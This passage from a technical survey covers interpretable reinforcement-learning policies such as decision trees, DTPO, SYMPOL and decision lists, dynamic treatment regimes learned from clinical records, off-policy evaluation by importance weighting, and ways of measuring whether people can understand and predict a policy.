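| Conservative Q-Improvement, tuned for reward | 20.2 | −18.6 |
| Conservative Q-Improvement, tuned for size | 7 | −27.2 |

The Pyeatt method, an older way of growing trees, adds a test when the changes in a leaf's estimates seem to come from two different groups of states. The test may make the estimates more accurate without changing any action, which Roth and colleagues think is why the method grows much larger trees.

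The length of training probably helped keep the smallest trees small. Their threshold started at ten million and took about 160,000 steps to fall to 1. A run of 500,000 steps therefore left time for about three tests, and a tree with three tests has seven nodes, as all ten trees did.

The study did not include a neural network for comparison, so it doesn't show how much return is lost by using small trees. The algorithm also never removes a test, and Vos and Verwer (2024) argue in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* that this makes early mistakes hard to correct. The algorithm would probably also struggle with XOR, for the same reason as CART.

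### Making each question an action

In *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021), Topin and colleagues train a neural network on a modified problem so that its policy amounts to a tree. At the start of each decision, the agent's input is only the range in which each feature can lie. The agent can take a real action or test whether a feature is above some threshold. A test leaves the patient or machine unchanged, narrows one range, and earns a fixed reward, usually a small penalty.

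Suppose each question costs 0.1 and a patient has a glucose of 12, rising by 1 an hour. One dosing decision could go as follows:

| Agent's choice | Known range of glucose | Known range of hourly change | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 to 20 | −5 to 5 | none |
| Ask whether glucose is above 10 | 10 to 20 | −5 to 5 | −0.1 |
| Ask whether the change is above 0 | 10 to 20 | 0 to 5 | −0.1 |
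| Inject 4 units | 0 to 20 again | −5 to 5 again | depends on the next reading |

The two questions are tests in a tree, and the injection is a leaf. The builder gets the other branches by checking what the policy would do after the opposite answers. Raising the penalty for asking a question favours shorter trees.

This works only if the policy's input is the ranges and not the feature values. A policy given the glucose of 12 would choose the injection without any tests, or start with a different test for each patient, whereas a tree starts every patient at the same test. The policy's choices also can't depend on earlier decisions or on chance, so the algorithm has to find a good deterministic, memoryless policy under partial observability, which is NP-hard in general.

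During training, a second network, called the critic, can use all the available information to estimate returns. These estimates help evaluate the policy's actions, and the builder discards the critic afterwards. Researchers call the policy the actor, and they call the method asymmetric actor-critic because the actor and critic receive different information.

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* reports that its method produced smaller trees and higher rewards than copying an expert. Kohler and colleagues point out that it did not check whether its trees were the best possible, so in 2023 they tried the approach on problems where the best tree was known. Each problem had 16 data points and two features, and a tree of depth 2 could classify every point correctly. They ran two actor-critic algorithms with two learning rates and five runs per problem, and neither consistently found the best tree.

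They then replaced both neural networks with tables and calculated every update exactly. This version found the best tree every time, so the approach itself was not at fault. Putting back either network made the results worse.

Training often failed by producing a tree with no questions. Asking a question lowers the agent's immediate reward and helps only if the right questions and actions follow. Early in training the agent hasn't learned those, so it stops asking before it can discover that asking helps. If the reward for asking is too high, the agent may instead never stop. On two small datasets, one of the algorithms usually kept asking forever when each question had a reward of 0.8.

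Kohler and colleagues' solution for classification does not carry over to sequential tasks. Tables also grow quickly. With $d$ features, $p$ thresholds per feature and up to $M$ questions, there can be $(2pd)^M$ combinations of ranges. Eight features, three thresholds per feature and three questions give about 110,000 combinations.

### DTPO: fitting a new hard tree each round

Vos and Verwer returned to the problem in 2024 with DTPO (Decision Tree Policy Optimization), which needs neither a teacher nor a table of transition probabilities. It starts with one leaf that gives every action the same probability, then repeats these steps:

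1. Run the current tree in the simulator for 10,000 steps.
2. Estimate the advantage of each action taken, with the help of a neural-network critic.
3. For each recorded state, use the gradient to set new target probabilities that favour actions with a positive advantage.
4. Fit a new tree to these targets with a standard greedy method, and keep it if it improves the training objective.

The gradient changes the target probabilities without passing through the tests, so the tests can stay hard. Suppose the current leaf pushes a cart left or right with equal probability. If pushing right works well when the pole leans right and badly when it leans left, the target probability of pushing right might be 70% in the first case and 30% in the second. The next tree can match these targets by testing the pole's angle.

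Each new tree replaces the old one, so anything missing from the latest batch is lost. DTPO therefore needs large batches, whereas a neural network can learn from small ones. Every ten rounds, Vos and Verwer test a copy of the tree in which each leaf takes only its most probable action, and they keep the best copy.

They compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 tasks, with at most 16 leaves per tree and three runs per method. They also trained neural networks with PPO and with DQN, a form of Q-learning that provided VIPER's teacher. The average returns on eight of the tasks were:

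| Task | VIPER tree | DTPO tree | DQN network | PPO network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 367 | 494 | 306 | 493 |
| Cart-pole, starting with the pole down | 444 | 414 | 599 | 517 |
| Pendulum with two actions | −207 | −628 | −154 | −149 |
| Frozen lake, 12 by 12 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| 3D navigation | 0 | 49.3 | 0 | 53.2 |
| Inventory | 9,659 | 8,606 | 9,658 | 10,153 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
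| Tiger chasing antelope | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |

VIPER had the higher average on ten of the 17 tasks and DTPO on the other seven. VIPER failed on 3D navigation because its teacher, a DQN network, earned no reward there. With an ideal teacher, it had solved an earlier, harsher version of the same task. DTPO and PPO are both weak on the large frozen lake because the only reward is for reaching the far side, and a policy that rarely gets there has little to learn from.

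The number of leaves a tree needed depended on the task. Four were enough for near-optimal balancing on cart-pole, and 16 for the pendulum. When the pole started in a hanging position, the tree needed at least 64.

### SYMPOL: a hard tree with a substitute gradient

SYMPOL, the method of Marton and colleagues, uses hard tests to choose actions and soft ones to calculate gradients. A test on feature $x_j$ with threshold τ is

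$$S(x)=\operatorname{round}\!\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x_j-\tau)}}\right)$$

With a glucose of 9 and a threshold of 10, the fraction is 0.27, which rounds to 0, or "no". When PPO calculates the gradient, it uses a straight-through operator, which ignores the rounding and takes the slope of the underlying curve, about 0.2 here. The slope shows that a lower threshold would move the answer towards "yes", even though a small change would not yet alter the action. SYMPOL chooses features in the same way, scoring each feature at every test and using the one with the highest score.

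People can therefore read the same tree that was trained. However, changing a test at the top of the tree can send many states down different branches, which makes training unstable. To reduce this instability, SYMPOL gathers more experience before each update as training goes on, up to 128 times the initial amount. It also handles continuous actions, such as how hard to accelerate.

Marton and colleagues averaged 25 test episodes per task, five from each of five trainings:

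| Task | SYMPOL tree | Hardened soft tree | Copied tree, depth 8 | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 128 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | −80 | −205 | −75 | −72 |
| LunarLander | −57 | −221 | −150 | 241 |
| Mountain car | 94 | −10 | 96 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −1,343 | −854 | −191 |

After pruning, SYMPOL's trees had 50.5 nodes on average, compared with 291.6 for the copied trees. Marton and colleagues call SYMPOL competitive with neural networks on most tasks. That is fair for three of the five tasks, but SYMPOL falls far short on LunarLander. Ringer and Tokic's pruned tree with 32 leaves did much better on a version of LunarLander with continuous engine power, so SYMPOL's poor result may be due more to its training than to the size of its trees.

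SYMPOL did better in grid worlds, where features record which object is in which square and a single yes-or-no test captures a useful fact. In a grid world where the agent has to find a gap in a strip of lava, SYMPOL scored 0.953, compared with 0.799 for the copied tree and 0.760 for the neural network.

In another grid world, reading the tree revealed a fault in the policy. The goal was always in the top right corner, and the SYMPOL agent reached it every time, but the tree contained no check for the goal. Instead, the agent followed the wall by keeping an empty square on its left, and avoided stepping into lava. When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. After they retrained it with random positions, the agent recognised the goal and walked to it. The neural networks had the same fault, but finding it would have required a suitable test.

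*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) argues that the method can work with any gradient-based reinforcement-learning algorithm. Marton and colleagues also ran it with A2C, but their main results come from PPO.

### Tuning rules without gradients

Evolutionary search needs no gradient, because it changes a policy at random, runs it, and keeps the changes that raise the return. In *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees*, Dhebar, Deb and colleagues (2020) first copy a neural network into a tree whose tests are formulas. They then cut away the lower part of the tree and use evolution to adjust the remaining numbers to maximize the return.

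One of their trees drives an underpowered car out of a valley with only two tests. It disagrees with the network in about 8% of states but reaches the goal in 99.8% of runs. In simplified notation, with $x$ for the scaled position and $v$ for the scaled speed, one of the tests is

$$\left|\,0.96-\frac{0.63}{x^{2}}+\frac{0.28}{v}-0.22\,xv\,\right|\le 0.36$$

A person with a calculator can apply this test but would struggle to explain it. On a continuous version of the same task, SYMPOL's tree has more tests but is easier to explain, because it mostly accelerates the car in the direction the car is already moving.

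A language model could write the candidate policies for such a search as short programs, since the simulator only has to run a program to score it. The builder would still need to test the highest-scoring program in new runs.

### Choosing a method and spotting failure

A builder can start by training two ordinary networks, one with DQN and one with PPO. In the 2024 comparison, VIPER tended to do well where DQN did, and DTPO where PPO did. If the DQN network is clearly better, copying it into a tree with VIPER is more promising. If the PPO network is better, DTPO or SYMPOL is worth trying, and SYMPOL is the natural choice for continuous actions.

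Conservative Q-Improvement suits tasks with a few discrete actions and features that are useful individually. Iterative bounding fits problems in which each measurement, such as a blood test, has a real cost, but it trains too unreliably to be a first choice. Soft trees are a reasonable option when one feature clearly dominates each test, because hardening then discards little.

Averages can hide failed runs. In the robot task, nine of the ten smallest trees averaged −18.8, so the tenth must have scored about −103. On the 8 by 8 frozen lake, DTPO averaged 0.42 over three runs with a standard error of 0.23, so the runs differed widely. The builder should therefore look at every run and retest the chosen tree.

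A tree that keeps growing while its return stays flat is probably adding tests that don't improve its decisions. Tightening the size limit may not help. When Roth and colleagues forced the Pyeatt method to produce trees of about 20 nodes, its average reward fell from −76 to −103.

A soft tree can perform well throughout training and then do much worse once it is hardened. On the pendulum task, the soft trees in Marton and colleagues' tests had an average return of −310, slightly better than SYMPOL, but hardening reduced this to −1,343. A builder who hardens a copy of the tree every few rounds and plots its return can see such a gap early enough to change the method.

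## Learning treatment rules from past records

A hospital that wants rules for treating depression or arthritis can rarely train a policy by trial and error. It has records of what doctors did and what happened to their patients, and sometimes data from a clinical trial.

Statisticians call the policy they fit to such data a dynamic treatment regime. It is a sequence of rules, one for each decision point, and each rule maps the patient's history so far to a treatment. A seizure score like 2HELPS2B gives a risk at one moment, whereas a regime might specify which drug to try first and what to do six weeks later if that drug hasn't worked.

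### Fitting the last decision first

Suppose that 2,000 patients with depression start on drug A or drug B, with 1,000 on each. Patients who respond within six weeks keep their drug. Of those who don't respond, three quarters stay on the same drug and one quarter switch to another. Chance decides both the first drug and who switches. At week 12, every patient gets a score from 0 to 100, where higher is better. The invented averages are:

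| First drug | Respond by week 6 | Score of responders | Score of non-responders who stay | Score of non-responders who switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 50% | 70 | 20 | 60 |

Patients who started on drug A average 51 at week 12, and those who started on B average 50. Drug A also has more responders at week 6. Starting with A looks better on both measures.

Backward induction begins with the last decision instead. Non-responders do better if they switch, by 10 points after A and by 40 points after B, so the last rule is "if the patient has not responded, switch". The analyst then works out what each first drug would achieve if doctors always followed that rule:

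- Starting with A gives 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 54.
- Starting with B gives 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 60 = 65.

The best regime therefore starts with B and switches patients who don't respond. The simple averages made B look worse than it was because most patients who didn't respond to it stayed on it. The calculation follows the Bellman equation, using averages from patient data instead of a table of transition probabilities.

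Real patients differ in many ways, so the analyst usually needs a statistical model to estimate these averages. *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (2025) describes two ways to use the last rule when learning the earlier ones. Q-learning replaces each patient's outcome with the one the model predicts under the best last treatment. A-learning keeps the observed outcome and adds the estimated loss from any departure from the last rule. For example, if a patient started on B, did not respond, stayed on it and scored 25, and the estimated loss from staying was 40, A-learning would use a score of 25 + 40 = 65 when comparing the first drugs. A-learning requires a model only of the difference between treatments, and this model can be a decision tree.

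### Decision lists for several stages

Zhang, Laber and colleagues (2016), in *Interpretable Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, used backward induction to fit one rule list per stage. Each condition tests at most two patient characteristics, and the builder caps the number of rules. The method has three steps:

1. Fit a flexible model that predicts the outcome of each treatment at the last stage.
2. Find a short list whose treatments have a high average predicted outcome.
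3. Recalculate every patient's expected outcome as if doctors followed that list, then repeat the procedure for the stage before.

Step 3 uses the short list rather than the treatments the flexible model rates best. This answers Grand-Clément and colleagues' objection to labels that assume optimal actions will follow. But under the regime's earlier rules, the mix of patients who reach the last stage might still differ from the mix in the data.

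The algorithm builds each list one rule at a time. To choose the first rule, it assumes that every patient outside the rule will get the treatment the flexible model rates best. Any loss in predicted outcome then comes from using a readable rule for the patients it covers. The algorithm looks for a rule with a small loss, with some preference for rules that cover more patients and test fewer characteristics.

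An earlier version assumed that all patients outside the first rule would get the same treatment, which could make it stop too soon. Suppose a drug helps patients with low or high readings but harms those in between. If treating everyone is better than any rule with a single cut-off, the earlier version would treat everyone. The newer version can begin with "if the reading is low, treat" and use later rules to separate the middle readings from the high ones.

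Zhang and colleagues tested the method on five simulated problems, with 1,000 datasets for each problem and sample size. They compared it with two forms of Q-learning, one based on linear models and the other on random forests. With 400 patients per dataset, the average outcomes were:

| Problem | Stages | Decision lists | Linear models | Random forests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear effects | 2 | 6.94 | 6.66 | 6.70 |
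| Linear effects | 2 | 3.73 | 3.75 | 3.71 |
| Cut-offs | 3 | 18.60 | 8.41 | 18.02 |
| Cut-offs with irrelevant measurements | 3 | 18.84 | 8.61 | 17.04 |
| Seven treatments | 10 | 26.80 | 16.65 | 24.73 |

The lists did better than the random forests on all five problems. With only 100 patients, their lead on the ten-stage problem was larger (23.68 against 17.83), but they fell slightly behind on the first problem. Zhang and colleagues suggest that simple rules generalise better from small samples.

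However, the three-stage problems are weak evidence about sequences. Their simulated treatments do not affect later measurements, and the best rule at each stage is a single cut-off, such as "treat if the measurement is above 30". Each problem amounts to three separate decisions that share one final outcome, and a decision list can represent the best policy exactly. In the two-stage and ten-stage problems, earlier treatments do affect what happens later.

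The paper also gives a statistical reason to keep lists short. When measurements are continuous, each additional rule lowers the guaranteed rate at which the method approaches its target as the number of patients grows.

### Two lists for bipolar depression

Zhang and colleagues also fitted lists to a trial from STEP-BD, an American research programme on bipolar disorder. All patients took mood stabilisers. At the start, a quarter were randomly assigned to add the antidepressant bupropion, a quarter to add paroxetine, and half to add a placebo. Patients who had responded after six weeks continued as before. Non-responders already taking an antidepressant were offered a higher dose, while those on placebo were randomly assigned to one of the two antidepressants. The outcome was a depression score at week 12, where lower was better.

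The fitted regime has two lists of three lines each:

```
Week 0: IF depression score is above 8.625, add bupropion
        ELSE IF depression score is at most 4.875 AND the patient is not white, add paroxetine
        ELSE add placebo

Week 6: IF mood-elevation score is at most 0.875, add bupropion
        ELSE IF depression score is above 8.5, add bupropion
        ELSE add paroxetine
```

A patient with a depression score of 7 would start on placebo, which means taking only the mood stabiliser. If that patient had not responded by week 6 and had a mood-elevation score of 1.5 and a depression score of 9, the second list would add bupropion.

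This regime covers two stages, but the trial offered a second choice of drug only to non-responders who had started on placebo. The second list therefore applies only to them, and the algorithm had fewer patients to learn it from.

An earlier analysis of the trial had found little overall benefit from adding antidepressants. The lists suggest that some patients may benefit, but the paper's main text gives no estimate of how much the regime would improve the average outcome. The rule that mentions race looks especially uncertain, since it applies to a narrow group and could be due to chance. Missing data add further doubt, because Zhang and colleagues left out patients with incomplete early records and used the last available score when the week-12 score was missing.

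They present such regimes mainly as a source of hypotheses for further studies, not as instructions for doctors. Readability helps because a psychiatrist can see the rule about race and ask whether there is any medical reason for it.

### Lists for one treatment choice, and trees for several

A treatment "regime" can cover just one stage of decision-making. In Zhang, Laber and colleagues (2015), *Using Decision Lists to Construct Interpretable and Parsimonious Treatment Regimes*, a regime is a single list that maps a patient's characteristics to one recommended treatment.

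The same is true of the cost-aware rules that Lakkaraju and Rudin (2016) present in *Learning Cost-Effective and Interpretable Regimes for Treatment Recommendation*. Their objective rewards good outcomes and penalises both the cost of treatment and the cost of gathering the information the rules use. The cost of gathering information depends on the order of the rules. Suppose the first rule uses only age and determines treatment for 700 of 1,000 patients, and the next needs a $50 breathing test. Only the remaining 300 patients need the test, so testing costs $15,000 instead of the $50,000 it would cost to test everyone.

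A companion paper, Lakkaraju (2016), *Learning Cost-Effective Treatment Regimes Using Markov Decision Processes*, reports experiments on records of bail decisions and asthma treatment. The search algorithm uses the MDP to model building the list of rules as a sequence of choices about which rule to add. The MDP does not model how a patient's asthma changes from visit to visit. The finished list makes one recommendation per person.

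Tree-based methods exist for regimes with several stages. Tao, Wang and Almirall published one called tree-based reinforcement learning in 2018, and *Model selection with uncertainty in estimating optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (2025) cites it among the methods in the field. *Censoring-Aware Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning for Estimating Dynamic Treatment Regimes with Censored Outcomes* (2025) addresses the common problem in medical data of a study ending, or a patient leaving it, before the outcome is known.

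### Estimating a policy's value from other people's decisions

A hospital would want to know how well a regime works before using it. Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's return from data collected while other decision-makers were acting. The most common approach, importance weighting, gives more weight to patients whose treatment was likely under the new policy but unlikely under the doctors' own decisions:

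$$\hat{J}(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,G_i,\qquad w_i=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\mu(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}$$

Here $n$ is the number of patients, $G_i$ is the total reward of patient $i$, and $T$ is the number of decisions. The numerator of each fraction is the probability that the new policy π would choose the treatment the patient actually received, and the denominator is the probability that the doctors' policy μ would choose it. If π prescribes a single treatment in each situation, every numerator is either 1 or 0, so a single disagreement with the doctors gives the patient a weight of zero.

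In the depression example, the new policy starts with B and switches non-responders. A patient who started on B and responded has a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, because half of all patients started on B. A non-responder who switched from B has a weight of 1/(0.5 × 0.25) = 8. Everyone else has a weight of zero. There are 500 patients in the first group and 125 in the second, so the estimate is

$$\frac{500\times 2\times 70+125\times 8\times 60}{2{,}000}=65$$

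This matches the result of backward induction. But the estimate uses only 625 of the 2,000 patients, and 125 of them supply half the total weight. The effective sample size measures this loss:

$$n_e=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{2{,}000^2}{500\times 2^2+125\times 8^2}=400$$

The estimate is therefore about as reliable as one based on 400 patients who all followed the policy.

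Importance weighting depends on three assumptions:

- **Overlap.** Doctors must sometimes have chosen each treatment that the policy recommends, for patients in the same state. If no doctor ever switched non-responders from B, the records would contain no evidence about switching them.
- **No unmeasured confounding.** Nothing missing from the records may affect both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Suppose doctors had switched only the non-responders who seemed most likely to recover. Their score of 60 would then partly reflect who they were, and the policy would do worse when applied to everyone.
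- **Accurate probabilities.** A trial sets the probability of each treatment in advance, but with ordinary records the analyst has to estimate it from the doctors' choices.

Randomising a decision guarantees the second condition for that decision. Matsson points out that no statistical test can confirm the condition for ordinary records. A readable model of the doctors' choices can help, since a specialist may notice that the model leaves out something doctors normally consider.

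Small errors in the probabilities multiply across decisions. If doctors choose a treatment with probability 0.5 at each of ten steps and the model estimates 0.45 each time, the weight given to that patient's record will be almost three times too large. How the model summarizes a patient's history also affects the weights. In the arthritis records, Matsson found that inverse probabilities grew much faster when the model used only the previous treatment than when it used the whole history.

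### How quickly the useful records run out

Suppose 10,000 patients each face ten decisions, and at each one doctors agree with the new policy half the time. Only one in 1,024 patients (0.5¹⁰) would receive treatment that matches the policy throughout, so about ten patients would count toward the estimate. Each would have a weight of 1,024, so a single unusual recovery could shift the estimate considerably. If doctors agreed with the policy 90% of the time, about 3,500 patients would count.

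Matsson shows that the loss can be just as severe with real records. He used Q-learning to derive a treatment policy for rheumatoid arthritis and evaluated it on an average of 779 patients, but the effective sample size was only three. Changing the policy to give every treatment at least a 1% chance raised it to five.

Doctors' varied habits add to the difficulty. Matsson and others examined 6,015 patients who began their first biologic or similarly targeted arthritis drug between 2012 and 2021. For longer sequences of treatment changes, they found almost as many distinct sequences as patients. The records therefore contain evidence about many alternative treatments, but very little about any particular long sequence.

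Several adjustments make the estimates more stable:

- Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which limits the effect of a few huge weights.
- Per-decision weighting counts a reward if the treatments up to that point agree with the policy, even if later ones don't. It helps little when the only reward comes at the end, such as whether the patient survived.
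- A model of the disease can predict what would have happened under other treatments, much as the ventilator simulation did. This introduces errors whenever the model is wrong.
- Doubly robust methods combine a model with importance weights.

None of these adjustments can supply evidence about treatments that doctors rarely gave. They all become less reliable as the policy differs more from what doctors did.

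An average also doesn't show where a policy departs from normal care. Matsson used the typical patients from a prototype network to compare doctors' choices with those of the AI Clinician, a sepsis policy that Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. For one typical patient early in treatment, the AI Clinician recommended vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, more aggressively than doctors used them. An intensive-care specialist could judge whether that was sensible without relying on the average.

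### Keeping to treatments that doctors often give

Matsson's main answer to the shortage of relevant records is to design a policy that can be tested on the available records. In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Litman and colleagues (2025) fit a tree to doctors' choices, so that each leaf groups patients whom doctors treated similarly. The new policy can choose only from the $k$ most common treatments in a patient's leaf.

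Suppose doctors gave the patients in one leaf drug A 60% of the time, drug B 25% and drug C 15%. With $k$ equal to 1, the policy always gives A. With $k$ equal to 2, it gives A about 71% of the time and B about 29%, the same ratio in which the doctors gave them. Another version also uses outcomes, and gives B if patients in the leaf did better on B than on A.

In chronic diseases, an ordinary decision tree tends to repeat the same tests for each current drug, because most patients continue their treatment. Matsson and colleagues therefore use separate trees for the first treatment, whether to switch, and which treatment to switch to. This raised the AUC for predicting doctors' choices in arthritis from 0.920 with a single tree to 0.949, compared with 0.918 for a recurrent neural network. In the thesis, the arthritis trees are small enough to read, with eight leaves in the tree that predicts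 switching and four in the tree that predicts the next treatment.

They tested the policies on two sets of records. The arthritis set had 1,565 patients with at least two years of follow-up and eight treatment options. The reward at each visit was 10 minus the disease-activity index at the next one, so higher values are better. The sepsis set had 11,482 intensive-care patients, with decisions every four hours for up to a day and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The final reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death. These are averages over 50 random splits of the data, with effective sample sizes in brackets:

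| Policy | Arthritis | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' actual decisions | −1.1 (779) | 71.6 (2,297) |
| Most common treatment | 0.7 (406) | 74.1 (64) |
| Three most common, in their usual proportions | −0.5 (639) | 75.1 (629) |
| Best outcome among the three most common | 3.2 (17) | 85.3 (7) |
| Deep Q-learning | 0.0 (5.3) | 89.3 (1.7) |
| Random treatment | 1.7 (1.3) | 97.9 (1.6) |

The last row shows why the effective sample size matters. In sepsis, choosing doses at random has the highest estimated reward, equivalent to about 99% survival, compared with 86% under the doctors. That result is implausible, and it rests on an effective sample of fewer than two patients. The high score for deep Q-learning is no better supported.

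The policies that use common treatments rest on far more data. In arthritis, always giving the most common treatment would lower the disease-activity index by an estimated 1.8 points per visit. In sepsis, using the three most common treatments would raise survival from about 86% to 88%. In both cases, every estimate in the middle half of the 50 was better than the result for current practice. This evidence is weaker than it may seem because all the splits reused the same patients.

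Limiting the policy to common treatments does not always leave enough data. When the arthritis policy could choose whichever of the two most common treatments in a leaf had the better outcome, its effective sample size fell from 406 to 19. Even the second most common treatment can be rare if nearly everyone in the leaf stays on the same drug.

The arthritis result also needs a cautious reading because the policy rarely recommends switching treatment. In the tree that predicts switching, a switch is more likely than not in only one leaf, which holds 1% of the decisions after the first. A policy that always picks the most common treatment would therefore continue the current one at least 99% of the time. Patients tend to stay on drugs that suit them, so those whose records match this policy may have done well partly for that reason. The weights adjust for recorded disease activity, but not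 for unrecorded side effects or complaints.

Matsson and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured confounders may remain and that they can't guarantee better results than current practice. They argue that a policy whose value can be estimated is more useful than a possibly better one that nobody can evaluate. This preference means their method can't discover a good treatment that doctors rarely use.

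### Testing a regime on new patients

A prospective trial could settle questions that past records leave open by randomly assigning new patients either to doctors who follow the learned rules or to usual care, then comparing the outcomes. None of the results described here for learned, readable regimes comes from such a trial. STEP-BD assigned patients to drugs at random, but Zhang and colleagues fitted their lists to its data afterwards, and no new patients were assigned to be treated according to those lists. Matsson and colleagues evaluated their policies only on past records.

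A trial would also avoid most of the loss of data. If doctors had agreed with each step of a ten-step policy half the time, only about one in 1,000 past patients would have followed it throughout and had an outcome that counts. If 1,000 new patients followed the policy throughout in a trial, all of their outcomes would count.

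## Checking whether people can understand and predict the policy

A policy that fits on half a page looks easy to understand, but understanding a policy involves three questions:

- Can a person find the next action?
- Can they foresee where the actions will lead?
- Can they tell why the actions serve the goal?

Suppose a decision tree for insulin dosing gives 4 units when glucose is above 10, or 2 units if the patient has also exercised that day. A nurse can find the dose in seconds, and simulatability in Lipton's sense concerns only this ability. To predict the patient's glucose at midnight, the nurse also needs to know how fast the insulin works and what the patient will eat, and neither is in the tree. To understand why the dose is lower after exercise, the nurse needs to know that exercise can keep lowering glucose for hours.

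### From one action to a whole run

Suppose that finding an action takes three tests and that each action has two possible outcomes. A person can follow one run for 20 steps with 60 tests, which is tedious but possible. However, the number of possible runs doubles at every step, so after 20 steps there are

$$2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$$

paths. A shorter tree would not reduce this number, because the branching comes from the environment. Many paths usually pass through the same states, so a computer with the transition probabilities can work state by state instead of path by path. A reader who has only the tree doesn't have those probabilities.

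A person may be able to answer the first two questions but not the third. Take the SYMPOL agent that always reached its goal by following a wall. Someone could have predicted its every move and its arrival, and still have assumed that it was looking for the goal.

A builder can start with the cheapest checks:

1. Measure the policy's size.
2. If the candidates have different forms, translate them into one language and compare them.
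3. Ask people to predict what the policy will do and to find its faults.
4. Prove any property that must always hold.
5. Run the policy and compare the results with what readers expected.

The first two checks bear only on how easily someone can find the next action or read the whole policy.

### What leaves, depth and operations measure

The number of leaves measures how much there is to read in the whole tree, while the depth is the largest number of tests that any one decision needs. Trees with the same number of leaves can have very different depths. With 128 leaves, a balanced tree has a depth of 7, but a one-sided tree, which is a rule list, has a depth of 127.

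Depth can also be misleading. If half the remaining cases leave the list at each rule, the average decision takes about two tests, fewer than in the balanced tree. A useful third measure is therefore the average number of tests per decision, counted over real runs.

Counting operations also includes the arithmetic inside each test. Dhebar and colleagues evolved a tree with only two tests to drive a car out of a valley. It would be among the simplest published policies by number of leaves or depth, but one of its tests requires squaring, dividing and taking an absolute value.

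None of these figures depends on what the tests mean. Replacing "bedtime glucose" with "feature 12" throughout a tree would not change its leaves, depth or operations. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge this weakness in their own leaf counts. The builder should also measure the tree that makes the decisions, since a displayed tree with a depth of three, like those in ReShap, can be a pruned version of a much larger one.

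### Comparing policies without human subjects

Leaf counts can't compare a tree with a formula or a small neural network. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, proposed a way to do this without recruiting people, since user studies are slow and expensive. They rewrite every policy as a plain Python program that does one operation at a time, which they call unfolding. They then take two measurements:

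- The time the program needs to choose one action stands for the effort of working out that action by hand.
- The program's size in bytes stands for the effort of reading the whole policy.

The rewriting matters because software can hide computation or add to it. In the earlier experiments with INTERPRETER, Kohler and colleagues found that trees with 64 tests took 236 microseconds per action when run through a standard machine-learning library and 79 when run as plain if-else programs. The trees were equally hard to read in both cases, so the difference came from the software.

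One of the unfolded policies drives the car out of the valley with three formulas:

```
push left  =  0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575
no push    = −0.205 × position + 22.592 × velocity − 0.630
push right = −0.763 × position +  8.237 × velocity + 0.054
Choose the action with the highest total.
```

If the car is at position −0.5 and moving left at velocity −0.03, the totals are 1.02, −1.21 and 0.19, so the policy pushes left. Working this out takes six multiplications, six additions or subtractions, and two comparisons. A tree of depth 3 with ordinary tests would need three comparisons.

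Kohler and colleagues used imitation learning to produce about 40,000 policies of four kinds: linear formulas, ordinary trees, trees whose tests combine features, and small neural networks. For each task, they kept the best policy of each kind and ran it for 100 new episodes on the same processor.

No kind of policy gave the best trade-off between return and interpretability on every task. A small neural network was best on LunarLander and a tree was best on Pong, by every measurement used. Simpler policies did not always get lower returns. On LunarLander, returns dropped only when the policies became very simple, and on Pong only fairly simple policies solved the game. None of the policies solved Seaquest, which had 180 input features in the version tested. The number of input features was the best predictor of how long a good policy took to choose an action.

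The two measurements sometimes give different results about which kind of policy is more interpretable. Trees choose actions faster than neural networks because each decision uses only one path through the tree, but a network can take up fewer bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Kohler and colleagues see the size result as support for Lipton's point that a compact network can be easier to grasp as a whole than a deep tree. The size result conflicts with the user studies from 2010 and 2011 that they cite, in which people found trees easier to understand than models built from equations. Byte count may be a poor guide to what people find readable.

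There are other reasons to doubt that a processor can stand in for a person. A computer multiplies 30.830 by 0.03 about as easily as it compares two numbers, but most people find the multiplication much harder. Clear names can even worsen a program's score, because `ball_height` takes up more bytes than `s[3]`. Kohler and colleagues checked their measurements against earlier findings about people, but did not run a new study with people.

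They also point out that someone supervising a policy would have to reread it at every step, so they tried adding up the time over whole episodes. This did not change the trade-offs. In tasks such as Acrobot, where an episode lasts until the agent succeeds, the total would count a policy that takes longer to succeed as harder to read. The total also covers only the path taken in a run, so it does not measure how well a person could foresee other paths.

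### Simple models and human judgement

The largest of the studies with people concerns single predictions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and only some participants could see its coefficients. The two models' rounded predictions were identical for almost all the apartments, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

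For each of 12 apartments, participants first guessed what the model would predict. They then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers measured three things:

| Measure | Result for the first experiment |
|---|---|
| Guessing the model's prediction | Best with two visible features |
| Following the model on typical apartments | No significant difference between two visible features and eight hidden ones |
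| Correcting a large mistake | Worse when the coefficients were visible |

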